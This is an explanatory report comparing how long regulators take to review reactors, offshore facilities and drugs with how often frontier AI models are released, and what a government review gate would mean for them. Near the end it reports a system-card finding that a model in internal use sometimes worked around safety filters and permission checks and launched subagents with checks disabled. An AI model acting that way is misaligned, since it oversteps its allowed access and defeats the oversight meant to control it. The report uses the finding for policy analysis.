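# How long safety reviews take for reactors, offshore platforms and drugs, compared with the pace of frontier AI releases

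## Permission gates and how their duration is measured

In some hazardous industries, a company needs a regulator's approval before it can build a plant or sell a product, and regulators usually say in advance how long they expect to take. Under the schedule that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in May 2025, the safety review of a new reactor takes 18 months. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore oil and gas regulator, has 90 days to respond to a safety case for a new facility, according to its *Safety cases and validation*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to act on most new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to its *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. PDUFA is the law under which drug companies pay fees towards the cost of review. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI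 systems of their day, the nearest American equivalent is a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register. Under its voluntary arrangement, developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

These review periods are measured differently, so the year and a half for a reactor cannot be compared directly with the 30 days for an AI model. The reactor and drug periods start only after the regulator has checked that the application is complete, the Australian period continues while the company answers questions, and the AI period ends without any decision. Since developers release new frontier models every few months or faster, whether a review could fit between two releases depends a good deal on what a law would count toward the review period.

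### Permission, inspection and liability

Britain's general workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the term "permissioning regime" in *Permissioning and licensing* to cover work that can start or continue only once the regulator has given its consent, issued a licence or accepted a safety case. A permission gate is a step in such work that the company may not lawfully take until the regulator has agreed to it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees British nuclear sites, calls much the same thing a "hold point" in *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023). A single plant can have many hold points. ONR sometimes puts one before construction, even though there may be no immediate nuclear hazard on the site, because early building work can rule out safer designs later.

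Inspection differs from a permission gate because it applies to a company that already has the right to operate, so production continues if the inspector is late. Under liability, a court awards damages after someone has been hurt, and the prospect of paying them is supposed to make the company careful beforehand. Only a gate costs the company money for each day that the regulator is slow, which is a large part of why gates have review clocks. In practice these instruments overlap. ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) explains that inspection findings are among the evidence ONR uses to decide whether to give permission.

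On its face, the American arrangement for AI is not a gate. Under a clause in the Federal Register text, the order does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can stay out of the scheme without breaching the order. It is less clear how voluntary the scheme is in practice. The White House finalised the testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. By mid-October it was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling it a de facto licensing system. Others want an explicit gate. *Certified Safe* (2024) argued for taking approval regulation of frontier AI seriously, but only once governments had made real progress on several preparatory measures.

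### What a safety case is

Many gates depend on a document that the company writes. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life. The structure has three layers. A claim is an assertion that the company must show to be true, for instance that the reactor fuel will stay intact as a barrier against the release of radioactive products in normal running and in foreseeable faults. An argument gives the reasoning behind the claim and states its assumptions. Evidence consists of the supporting facts, such as calculations, test results and operating records.

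The company owns the safety case and stays legally responsible for it, and the regulator judges whether it is adequate. The case covers a specific site, facility or activity, and ONR expects an adequate one before a project moves to its next stage. Early in the design, an adequate case is mostly a statement of intent and principles, while a plant in operation needs developed arguments supported by evidence. ONR also wants the case to set out its weak points and uncertainties, even though the company is using it to obtain permission.

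Safety cases can become paperwork with little practical use. An appendix to ONR's guide covers the failings of the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The guide replaced two older ones in June 2026, after a government review had called for simpler cases. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the aim as a return to practical documents that operators use, instead of ones they write mainly to satisfy the regulator. Longer safety cases also take more time to write and review.

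### The stages of a review

Most of the regimes follow roughly the same order, and the work begins before the formal filing. The FDA strongly encourages a company to meet its reviewers at least two months before it submits, so that they can agree on what a complete application will contain. In Australia some of this pre-application work is compulsory. The operator must register and agree with the regulator, NOPSEMA, on the scope of any validation, a separate technical check by people who meet set criteria. For a new production facility, the operator also submits a design notification, and NOPSEMA comments on it before the first safety case arrives.

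Early contact with a company saves time later, but it also carries risks. ONR tells its inspectors that early contact helps them understand a proposal and influence it while the design can still change. It also warns them that engaging too early or too often can compromise ONR's independence and lead a company to assume that ONR has accepted an immature draft.

The applicant then files, and the regulator checks the submission for completeness. The FDA's check lasts 60 days for a drug with a new active ingredient, and the agency can refuse to file an incomplete application. NOPSEMA's check is more formal than technical. Staff confirm that the right person has submitted the case, that its legal basis is clear and that any validation scope has been agreed, and they may return a submission that fails.

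Regulators examine only a sample of the submission in the technical review that follows. ONR describes its reading as targeted and risk-informed, with inspectors deciding where to look based partly on the hazard, the novelty and the company's record. NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025) lists some items that assessors always examine in detail, such as whether the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident. For a new case, assessors normally choose at least three more topics, two of them about specific major accidents where possible.

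Regulators differ in how they count the time an applicant spends answering questions during a review. A clock stop pauses or extends the review period while the applicant finds the answer. NOPSEMA has no clock stop for safety cases. It limits itself to two written requests for information on a new case, except in exceptional circumstances, and allows at least 30 days for each reply. Its reasoning is that an operator who has not supplied the material after two requests probably cannot. At the FDA, a major amendment from the company, such as a new clinical study report, may move the target date back by three months, once per review cycle.

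Applicants can often revise and resubmit after a refusal. When the FDA does not approve a drug, its letter lists the deficiencies and, where appropriate, what the company must do about them. If the company resubmits, the FDA sets a new review target of two or six months, depending on how much has changed. The company can also dispute the decision, and the FDA's goals cover how it handles major disputes. In Australia, an operator whose new safety case fails must get a reasonable chance to amend it, which NOPSEMA takes to mean up to 180 days. The amended version then starts a new 90-day review period.

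### What the reported number counts

For a drug with a new active ingredient under standard review, the FDA's target is ten months. The count begins when the 60-day filing period ends, so the company waits about 12 months after submitting the application. The wait is at least 14 months counted from the pre-submission meeting, and a major amendment can extend that to 17. The goal is to "review and act on" the application, and a letter turning the drug down satisfies it, so the FDA can meet its target on a drug that reaches patients two years later or never. For a new drug application without a new active ingredient, the ten months run from receipt, so the wait is two months shorter.

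The NRC's schedule and Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, both set 18 months for reactor reviews, but the periods start and end at different points. The NRC's period runs from the end of the acceptance review, which checks that the application is complete, to the final safety evaluation, which comes before the licensing decision. The order's period runs from the first required step in the process to the final decision. A review that exactly met the NRC's milestone could therefore exceed the order's limit by the length of the acceptance review plus any time between the evaluation and the decision.

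NOPSEMA counts its 90 days differently for safety cases and design notifications. For a safety case, the clock keeps running while NOPSEMA waits for the operator's answers, so an operator that takes 30 days over each of two replies uses up 60 of the 90 days. For a design notification, a request for information will "stop the clock" until the last answer arrives, according to NOPSEMA's *Design Notification Scheme Assessment Policy* (2025). A design review can therefore last far longer than 90 calendar days and still be on time.

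None of these clocks includes evidence time, the time a company needs to produce what the regulator will read. The FDA expects the original application to contain the full report of a Phase 3 trial, the large late-stage test in patients. A company may agree to send a few lesser items up to 30 days later. The FDA's example is 15-month data on a drug's stability to update 12-month data. More staff or better organisation can shorten a review, but evidence time often has a minimum that money can't reduce, such as the 12 months needed for 12-month stability data.

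The AI order does not separate testing from review in this way, and it does not require the developer to submit finished evidence. The government gets access to the model, and to learn anything the developer has not told them, officials must run tests and interpret the results within the same 30 days. The window is therefore shorter than a direct comparison with a drug review suggests, because drug testing is finished before the review clock starts.

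### Deadlines, targets and what happens when time runs out

NOPSEMA's 90-day deadline is set in regulations, while the FDA's ten months are a performance target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*, the agency negotiates its goals with industry before each five-year renewal of the fees, which companies pay in exchange for the commitment. The goal is to act on 90% of applications in time, so the FDA can be late on one in ten and still meet it. The NRC's milestones fall between a legal deadline and a target. A statute requires the agency to set them and to report late evaluations, but Executive Order 14300 calls them "nonbinding" and demands fixed deadlines instead, which the NRC has left to a future rulemaking. ONR's usual three months for a permission is the least binding of these figures, because it is planning advice that varies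 with the scope and quality of the submission.

Some statutory deadlines can be met without a final decision. Within the 90 days, NOPSEMA must accept the safety case, reject it, or tell the operator that it cannot decide yet and propose a timetable.

When a time limit expires, one of four things can happen. The first is approval by default, where the proposal is approved if the regulator hasn't responded. No reactor licence, offshore safety case or new drug in these regimes is approved that way. The AI arrangement comes closest in effect, because the developer never needs permission and may go ahead after at most 30 days, whatever officials think of the model. ONR can deliberately produce a similar result by accepting a submission "for information only", which implies that the company may proceed, but in that case an inspector has looked at the proposal and chosen to let it pass.

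The opposite rule is refusal by default, and NOPSEMA leans towards it. If assessors cannot accept a safety case in time, NOPSEMA's policy is to treat that as a sign of poor quality, and it prefers rejecting the case by the deadline to asking another round of questions. An official still has to make the decision, but the time pressure falls on the applicant. The third possibility is an extension, which is partly why NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Lifecycle Management* tells operators to submit well ahead of the planned work. The last possibility is that nothing happens. A drug application that passes its target date stays under review, and the delay appears in the FDA's statistics.

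### When a review is a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is a review that could not, in practice, have ended in refusal or changes. Length alone is not enough to tell whether a review was a rubber stamp, but four questions can help.

1. **Do applications get refused or changed?** Refusals alone are a poor measure, since a company may drop or repair a weak proposal before the formal decision. NOPSEMA has no power to reject a design notification at all, yet its comments can change the design, and an operator who ignores them risks a rejected safety case later.

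2. **Does the reviewer see evidence that the applicant did not select?** NOPSEMA generally assumes that what the operator writes is correct, which is a real limit on its review. Against that, it picks its own topics and draws where possible on earlier inspections and investigations. The FDA can inspect the factories where a company makes its drug, and ONR can send inspectors to the site.

3. **Can the reviewer stop the clock or refuse when time runs out?** A regulator that can do neither has to wave through whatever it has not finished reading. The FDA's single extension and NOPSEMA's preference for rejection are two answers to the same problem, and NOPSEMA's is the cheaper one for a regulator in a hurry.

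4. **Do staff numbers match the load?** Drug companies' fees pay for additional reviewers and support staff, as the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports* explain, so the industry that wants speed also pays for the people who provide it. Where staffing falls behind and the clock is only a target, decisions come late. Where the clock is binding, the shortage is harder to see from outside, because the decisions still arrive on time and the reviewers have simply read less.

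## How often frontier AI models are released

The number of reviewers a regulator needs depends on how often applications arrive, and AI developers would apply often. Between August 2025 and November 2026, the median gap between new top models was ten or eleven weeks at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting smaller models too, it was four weeks or less. At the pace of top-model releases, a company whose model entered an 18-month review would finish about eight more top models before it got a decision.

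### The main releases

Each developer sells several sizes of model at once. Anthropic's Claude models come as Haiku (the smallest), Sonnet and Opus, and in June 2026 the company added a tier called Fable above Opus. OpenAI has called its sizes Luna, Terra and Sol since GPT-5.6, and it added Astra above Sol in GPT-6. Google's Gemini models include a fast line called Flash and a larger one called Pro.

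For OpenAI and Anthropic, a main release here means a new model in the highest tier that the general public could buy, excluding models for one kind of work, such as coding. For Google, each new version of Flash counts as a main release until Gemini 4, because Flash was updated more often than Pro. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) still listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as the Pro text model on 4 August 2026, while Flash had been updated twice since the spring.

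| Developer | Main release | Date | Days since the previous one | Smaller models released before the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | – | – |
| | GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | – |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | – |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 84 | GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17 Mar) |
| | GPT-5.5 | 24 Apr 2026 | 50 | – |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 76 | Terra and Luna (same day) |
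| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 Sep), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 Sep), GPT-6.1 Terra (26 Oct) |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | – | Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Haiku 4.5 (15 Oct) |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 | – |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb) |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | – |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | – |
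| | Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 | Sonnet 5 (30 Jun), Opus 5 (24 Jul) |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 84 | Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Sonnet 5.5 (28 Sep), Haiku 5.5 (7 Oct) |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 69 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | – | – |
| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 Jul 2026 | 63 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (same day) |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash | both by 8 Oct 2026 | – | – |
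| | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | – | – |

Most of these dates come from the companies' own notices, chiefly OpenAI's *Changelog*, Anthropic's *Release notes* and, for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The date for GPT-6.2 comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies OpenAI's notices, and the date for Opus 4.1 comes from Headless Mode's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Among Google's models, the date for 3.5 Flash comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, the date for 3.6 Flash from Tech Dev Notes, and the date for Gemini 4 Argon from Google. Google replaced 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash on 8 October, so both were out by then, but the table has no exact launch dates for them.

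Launch dates can be off by a few days because companies release a model to different customers at different times. AI News Today dates the launch of GPT-5.5 to 23 April, a day before OpenAI offered it to software developers. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and was due to reach paying users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

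The median interval between OpenAI's releases is 75 days, based on seven intervals of 28, 50, 56, 75, 76, 84 and 98 days, sorted by length. Anthropic's median is 70 days, from intervals of 12, 42, 69, 70, 73, 84 and 111 days. Google's five main releases came within 147 days, an average of 37 days apart, but its median can't be calculated without exact dates for two of them.

Anthropic's shortest interval, the 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, is a little misleading because Fable 5 opened a new tier and did not replace Opus 4.8. The 84 days that followed include 19 in which Anthropic had taken Fable 5 offline after a US export-control order. Even so, its releases have sped up. In February 2026, Headless Mode described Anthropic's Opus releases as roughly quarterly, and the three intervals up to then, starting from Opus 4 in May 2025, averaged 86 days. The five intervals since have averaged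 55 days.

Anthropic has also called for the industry to pace the development of frontier models. Opus 5.5 was its first release after that call, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and came three weeks after Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 followed within the next 48 days. The gaps between Anthropic's releases had not lengthened by November.

### How the median changes with the count

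A law that required a review of "each new model" would have to define one, and the definition changes the interval a great deal.

| What counts as a release | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number generations only | 392 days (one interval) | 383 days (one interval) |
| Main releases | median 75 days | median 70 days |
| Main releases, with restricted previews | median 69 days | median about 65 days |
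| Every size of general-purpose model | median 28 days | median 24 days |

The first row gives the time from GPT-5 to GPT-6 and from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5. A regulator that reviewed only whole-number generations would receive about one model a year from each company. Even if each review took 18 months, its queue would hold only one or two models per company.

Companies choose their models' version numbers, which are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Anthropic changed only the second digit between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but its *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports much higher scores for the newer model. The score rose from 32.4% to 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, and from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work. Companies also use the word "generation" differently. When OpenAI introduced the Sol, Terra and Luna names, it said that the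 number identifies a model's generation, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. By that definition, GPT-5.6 is its own generation.

Specialised models raise a similar problem. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, launched on 5 February 2026, as its most capable coding agent and as combining coding with general-purpose intelligence. Counting this one model as a main release lowers OpenAI's median from 75 days to 56.

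A restricted preview is a release to selected organisations before, or instead of, general release. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers on 26 June 2026, at the government's request, and to the public 13 days later. Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Dating GPT-5.6 from its preview and counting Mythos Preview as a release shortens each company's median interval between releases by about a week or less. Restricted previews matter more for deciding when a review should begin.

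Anthropic now releases its strongest models in pairs. Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but only organisations Anthropic has verified can use it. One review could cover the model they share, but Fable 5.2, the public version, also needs a check on whether its safeguards work.

When models of every size are counted, the median gap between releases falls to about four weeks for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The shortest gap is 7 days for OpenAI and 6 for Anthropic. Google's average stays at 37 days because its one smaller model in the table, 3.5 Flash-Lite, came out on the same day as 3.6 Flash. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI's pace as having fallen behind its rivals', which the broad count helps explain. OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level on main releases, but between GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI released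 only the GPT-5.6 family, while Anthropic released five models.

The smallest changes get no new version number. OpenAI's notes for early 2026 list adjustments to how long a model thinks, a new default personality and several updates to the fast models in ChatGPT. Most of these would hardly deserve a review, but a small update can still affect safety. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. A definition of a release broad enough to include that update would also include dozens of harmless ones, and a narrower definition would depend on the company to identify the updates that matter.

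### From the end of training to release

Developers rarely announce when a model finishes training, so the best public clue is its knowledge cutoff, the date of the newest material in its training data. APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to AI models, gives GPT-6 Astra's cutoff as 30 April 2026, and OpenAI released the model 126 days later. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from DeepLearning.AI, gives Claude Opus 5's cutoff as May 2026 and its release date as 24 July, a gap of 54 to 84 days.

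These gaps are probably upper limits on the time between the end of training and release, because some training normally happens after the data cutoff. The cutoff is also a rough measure, since developers can add newer material late in training. On these figures, a finished model is released within weeks, or at most a few months.

Companies already spend part of that wait on safety work. After GPT-5.6 Sol went to its first customers, people were due to spend two more weeks trying to break its safeguards before the general launch, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI also slowed GPT-6 Astra's release to add testing after determining that the model's hacking skills could reach the "critical" level in its own safety framework. Anthropic released a public version of Mythos less than three months after judging that no existing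 safeguards were sufficient for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A 30-day government review might add little delay if it ran at the same time as this work, but it would add the full 30 days if it could start only after the company had finished its own tests.

Staff at the developer may be using the model throughout this period. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports its test results, includes findings from monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or started subordinate agents with the checks turned off. These cases happened during real work inside the company, so a gate at public release would not have prevented them. A regulator concerned about this risk would need an earlier gate, much as ONR sometimes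 puts a hold point before construction begins.

### How many models would be under review at once

The average number of models in a review queue is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one spends there. If a company released a model every two months, an 18-month review would leave nine of its models under review at any time. A 90-day review would leave about one and a half on average, and a 30-day review about half, so the regulator would be reviewing one of the company's models about half the time.

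This calculation should use the average interval, which is slightly shorter than the median here. OpenAI's seven intervals add up to 467 days and Anthropic's to 461, so each company made a main release every 66 or 67 days on average. The table applies the companies' actual rates to the review lengths described earlier. The 12-month length is roughly the wait for an FDA decision on a new drug.

| Length of review | One company, new generations only | One company, main releases | OpenAI and Anthropic, main releases | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, every size |
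|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.4 | 8.3 | 17 | 46 |
| 12 months | 0.9 | 5.5 | 11 | 30 |
| 90 days | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

If each review took 18 months, the regulator would be reviewing 46 models at once, and most would be out of date before it reached a decision. With 30-day reviews, the number under review looks manageable on any definition, at least for three companies.

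These figures assume that there are enough reviewers to start reviewing every model on the day it arrives, each review takes exactly the full period, and every model passes the first time. Relaxing any of these assumptions makes the queue longer. A team that could review only one model at a time, at 90 days each, would complete about four a year. A single company would send it five or six main releases a year, so the backlog from that company alone would grow by about one and a half models a year. If one review in four ended in refusal, and each refused model came back for another full review with the same odds, the workload would rise by a third.

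Releases also bunch together, which averages don't show. OpenAI and Anthropic had six launches between 1 and 29 September 2026: Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol with Luna, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. If each had needed a 30-day review that ended on its launch day, all six would have been under review on 31 August, compared with an average of fewer than two for the two companies, counting models of every size. A regulator with a binding deadline would need enough staff for the peak.

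### Whether the next model has to wait

How much a review slows AI development depends on what the company may do while it waits. Under some reviews, the company can submit a finished model and keep building the next, as a drug company continues its other projects while the FDA reviews an application. Each release is then delayed by the length of the review, T, but the interval between releases, I, stays the same.

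If a 90-day gate of this sort had applied to OpenAI's recent models from the dates they were ready to launch, GPT-6 Astra would have come out on 2 December 2026 instead of 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-February 2027. They would still have come out 75 days apart. An 18-month review would have kept GPT-5 off the market until February 2027. OpenAI's own models would be as advanced as they are now, but the public would be a year and a half behind.

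That gap is bad for safety as well as for customers. The company could keep using each model internally throughout the review, unless the gate also covered internal use. With a 90-day review and a main release every 66 days, the company would usually have finished the next model before it received the regulator's findings on the last one.

If a gate holds up development, so that the company may not start on its next model until the regulator has approved the current one, the interval between releases becomes I + T. A 30-day review would lengthen a 66-day interval to 96 days, a 90-day review to 156 days, and an 18-month review to 614 days, or about 20 months. OpenAI released eight main models in the 15 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2. With a 90-day gate that held up development, it would have released about four. The queue would never hold more than one main model per company, so the regulator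 would need fewer staff, but the company would have a much stronger reason to complain about slow reviews.

The formula I + T assumes that a company builds one model at a time, but OpenAI probably worked on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra at the same time. Astra's training data ends on 30 April 2026, ten weeks before the general release of GPT-5.6. If OpenAI had been unable to start work on Astra until GPT-5.6 had cleared its review, the interval between the two releases would have been at least T plus the 126 days from Astra's data cutoff to its release. With a 90-day review, that is at least 216 days, compared with 146 days if the review is simply added to the actual gap of 56 days. Requiring each model to clear review before work starts on the next would therefore cause longer delays for developers whose projects overlap more.

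## Nuclear reactor licensing in the United States and Britain

In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved construction of three power plants, and its staff finished each safety review in about 18 months or less. The agency's best-known earlier reviews took more than twice as long. The NRC has published much of the paperwork behind the change, and at least one critic has argued in detail that the agency saved time by putting off hard questions. The three permits are therefore good evidence of how a slow regulator speeds up and what it may give up to do so.

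### Vogtle and NuScale

Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008 to build and run two large reactors at its Vogtle site in Georgia. The NRC accepted the application two months later, finished its safety evaluation in August 2011 and voted four to one in February 2012 to grant the licences. The safety evaluation was finished 38 months after acceptance, and the decision came just under four years after filing. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment that the plant would apply the lessons of the 2011 Fukushima accident.

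Vogtle received combined licences, which allow a company to build a plant and, if it passes a set of inspections, operate it without a second application. The second of the two reactors entered service in April 2024, 16 years after the application was filed. The review took about a quarter of that time, and construction took most of the rest.

NuScale, a developer of small reactors, asked the NRC at the end of 2016 to certify its design. Certification approves a standard design independently of any site, and later applicants can rely on it. The staff accepted the application in March 2017 and finished the final safety evaluation 41 months later, in August 2020. Because certification is issued as a regulation, the NRC then had to write a rule, which took effect in February 2023. The process took more than six years, and nobody has built the certified design.

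NuScale's second review was much faster. The NRC accepted an application for a larger version, the US460, in July 2023 and approved it in May 2025, the same month President Trump signed his order on reactor licensing. The approval was legally simpler because the NRC did not have to issue a rule. Even so, reviews had begun to get shorter before the order could have had any effect.

### The 18-month schedule and its legal status

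Congress had been pressing the NRC to work faster for some years. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 required the agency to set milestones and report late evaluations, and the ADVANCE Act of July 2024 revised those requirements. The 2024 act also cut the hourly rate that the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025).

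In Executive Order 14300, Trump directed the NRC to decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within 12. He also wanted shorter limits for particular reactor types where appropriate. The NRC changed its milestones to match, effective 23 May 2025, the day he signed the order.

| Request | Months from acceptance to final safety evaluation |
|---|---|
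| New reactor licence, construction permit, early site permit or design certification | 18 |
| Restart of a closed reactor | 18 |
| Renewal of a reactor licence | 12 |
| Most changes to an operating reactor's licence | 12 |
| Increase in a reactor's power output | 6 to 12, depending on the type of increase |
| Transfer of an operating light-water reactor's licence | 8 |
| Emergency or other urgent change to an operating reactor's licence | 1 |

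The one-month milestone applies, for example, where a plant might otherwise have to shut down. It's feasible because the NRC already knows the plant and has to judge only the change. The 2026 renewal of the AP1000 design certification worked similarly. Westinghouse, the designer, asked the NRC to bring the certificate into line with the reactors at Vogtle, including changes the agency had already approved there. The staff accepted the request in April and promised a safety evaluation in four months, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026.

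The 18 months are a maximum, and the NRC now often promises a shorter review. In the same status report, it expected to spend 15 months reviewing an early site permit in North Carolina, 16 months on a university research reactor in Illinois, and 13 months on permission for early construction work at the Palisades site in Michigan.

These periods end at the staff's final safety evaluation, so they exclude the hearing that a construction permit for a power reactor requires and the commissioners' decision to authorise the permit. They cover technical reports that form part of an application, but not those a company submits before it applies.

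At the beginning of December 2026, the NRC had still not made the fixed deadlines binding. Trump's order required it to propose new rules within nine months and issue final ones within 18, by late November 2026. The agency published its main proposal on reactor licensing on 16 July 2026, nearly five months late.

In the meantime, the NRC has given itself a financial reason to keep to the schedule. It bills applicants by the hour, and since 1 October 2026 it has capped the total it can charge for each review. Under the order, such caps are meant to enforce the deadlines, since the NRC can't bill a company indefinitely for a slow review. In August the agency also gave its staff examples of what might count as "applicant failure". This looks like the start of a rule for delays that are the company's own fault, which would work much like a clock stop.

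### Three construction permits

The three plants use very different reactors. Kemmerer, in Wyoming, has a reactor cooled by liquid sodium and belongs to a subsidiary of TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, plans a boiling-water reactor at Clinch River. Long Mott, in Texas, would supply power and steam to a Dow chemical works from four small gas-cooled reactors.

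| | Kemmerer | Clinch River | Long Mott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 28 Mar 2024 | 28 Apr 2025 (first part), 20 May 2025 (second part) | 31 Mar 2025 |
| Accepted for review | 21 May 2024 | 9 Jul 2025 | 12 May 2025 |
| Final safety evaluation | 1 Dec 2025 (date announced) | 25 Jun 2026 | 30 Oct 2026 |
| Permit approved | 4 Mar 2026 | 29 Sep 2026 | 9 Nov 2026 |
| Acceptance to safety evaluation | 18.4 months | 11.5 months | 17.6 months |
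| Acceptance to approval | 21.4 months | 14.7 months | 17.9 months |
| Filing to approval | 23.2 months | 17.0 months | 19.3 months |

The filing and acceptance dates come from the NRC's status report and, for Kemmerer, from the *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025), in which the NRC staff recommended the permit to the commissioners.

The reported length of the Kemmerer review depends on which start and end dates are used. The NRC (2026) announced that its staff had finished the technical review in less than 18 months. Counted from the acceptance letter, 18 months ended on 21 November 2025. The staff's paper dates the safety evaluation to November, without giving a day, while the press release dates it to December. The claim could therefore be wrong by a few days if the count starts from the letter, but it holds if the count starts on 4 June 2024, when the NRC published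 the notice that it had docketed the application.

The NRC's review of TerraPower's construction permit application for the first Natrium plant took nearly 22 months if counted to the commissioners' decision, 23 if counted from the day TerraPower filed, or 24 if counted from March to March. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant* reported an 18-month review that finished after the hearing, but the hearing took place after those 18 months had ended.

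How early the review finished also depends on the end point. The NRC first allowed 27 months, until August 2026. It completed the safety evaluation about nine months before that date and issued the permit about five months before it. In July 2025 the agency moved its target for a decision up to the end of the year, then missed it by three months, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026). The staff considered Kemmerer outside the scope of Trump's order. Had the order's 18 months applied from the day of filing, they would have run out in September 2025, before the review was finished.

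The NRC reported that its Clinch River review took 14 months, measured to the decision. It had originally expected to need 17, according to World Nuclear News' *Clinch River application accepted for review*. TVA had the advantages of a familiar type of reactor, of which its design is a variant, and an early site permit held since 2019, which meant the NRC had already examined whether the location was suitable. The staff revised its estimate of the work from 25,000 hours to about 16,500, according to Nuclear News' *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026). The lower figure is roughly nine people working full time for a year.

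The NRC issued Long Mott's permit almost exactly 18 months after accepting the application, and only ten days after the final safety evaluation. At each of the other two plants, the permit came about three months after the evaluation. The staff had planned an advance version of the Long Mott evaluation for the end of August, so the commissioners could probably begin their own work before the final text was ready. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, cited the permit as proof that the agency could do rigorous reviews on predictable timelines.

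The order's 18-month limit runs from the first required step to the final decision. If the first step is the filing, only Clinch River would have met the limit. Long Mott would have missed it by nearly six weeks.

These applicants may not have needed such fast reviews. Dow has not decided whether to build Long Mott, and expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. TVA had not announced a construction date when it received its permit. A reactor developer has years of building ahead after the permit, so a few months' delay in the review may matter little, whereas an AI developer usually has a finished product ready to release.

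### What the second review is for

A construction permit doesn't allow the owner to load fuel. That requires an operating licence, which has a separate application and 18-month milestone. The Vogtle licences covered both construction and operation, so comparing Vogtle's 38 months with Kemmerer's 18 is misleading. Two reviews at the milestone length would take 36 months, only two fewer than Vogtle's. The main gain is that the second review can overlap with construction, so the company waits less.

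Under NRC regulations, a construction permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant requests that approval. TerraPower's subsidiary did not request it for Kemmerer, so the staff made no findings of that kind. They instead judged whether the preliminary design gave enough assurance that the final design would meet the requirements, and whether the missing information could "reasonably be left for later consideration".

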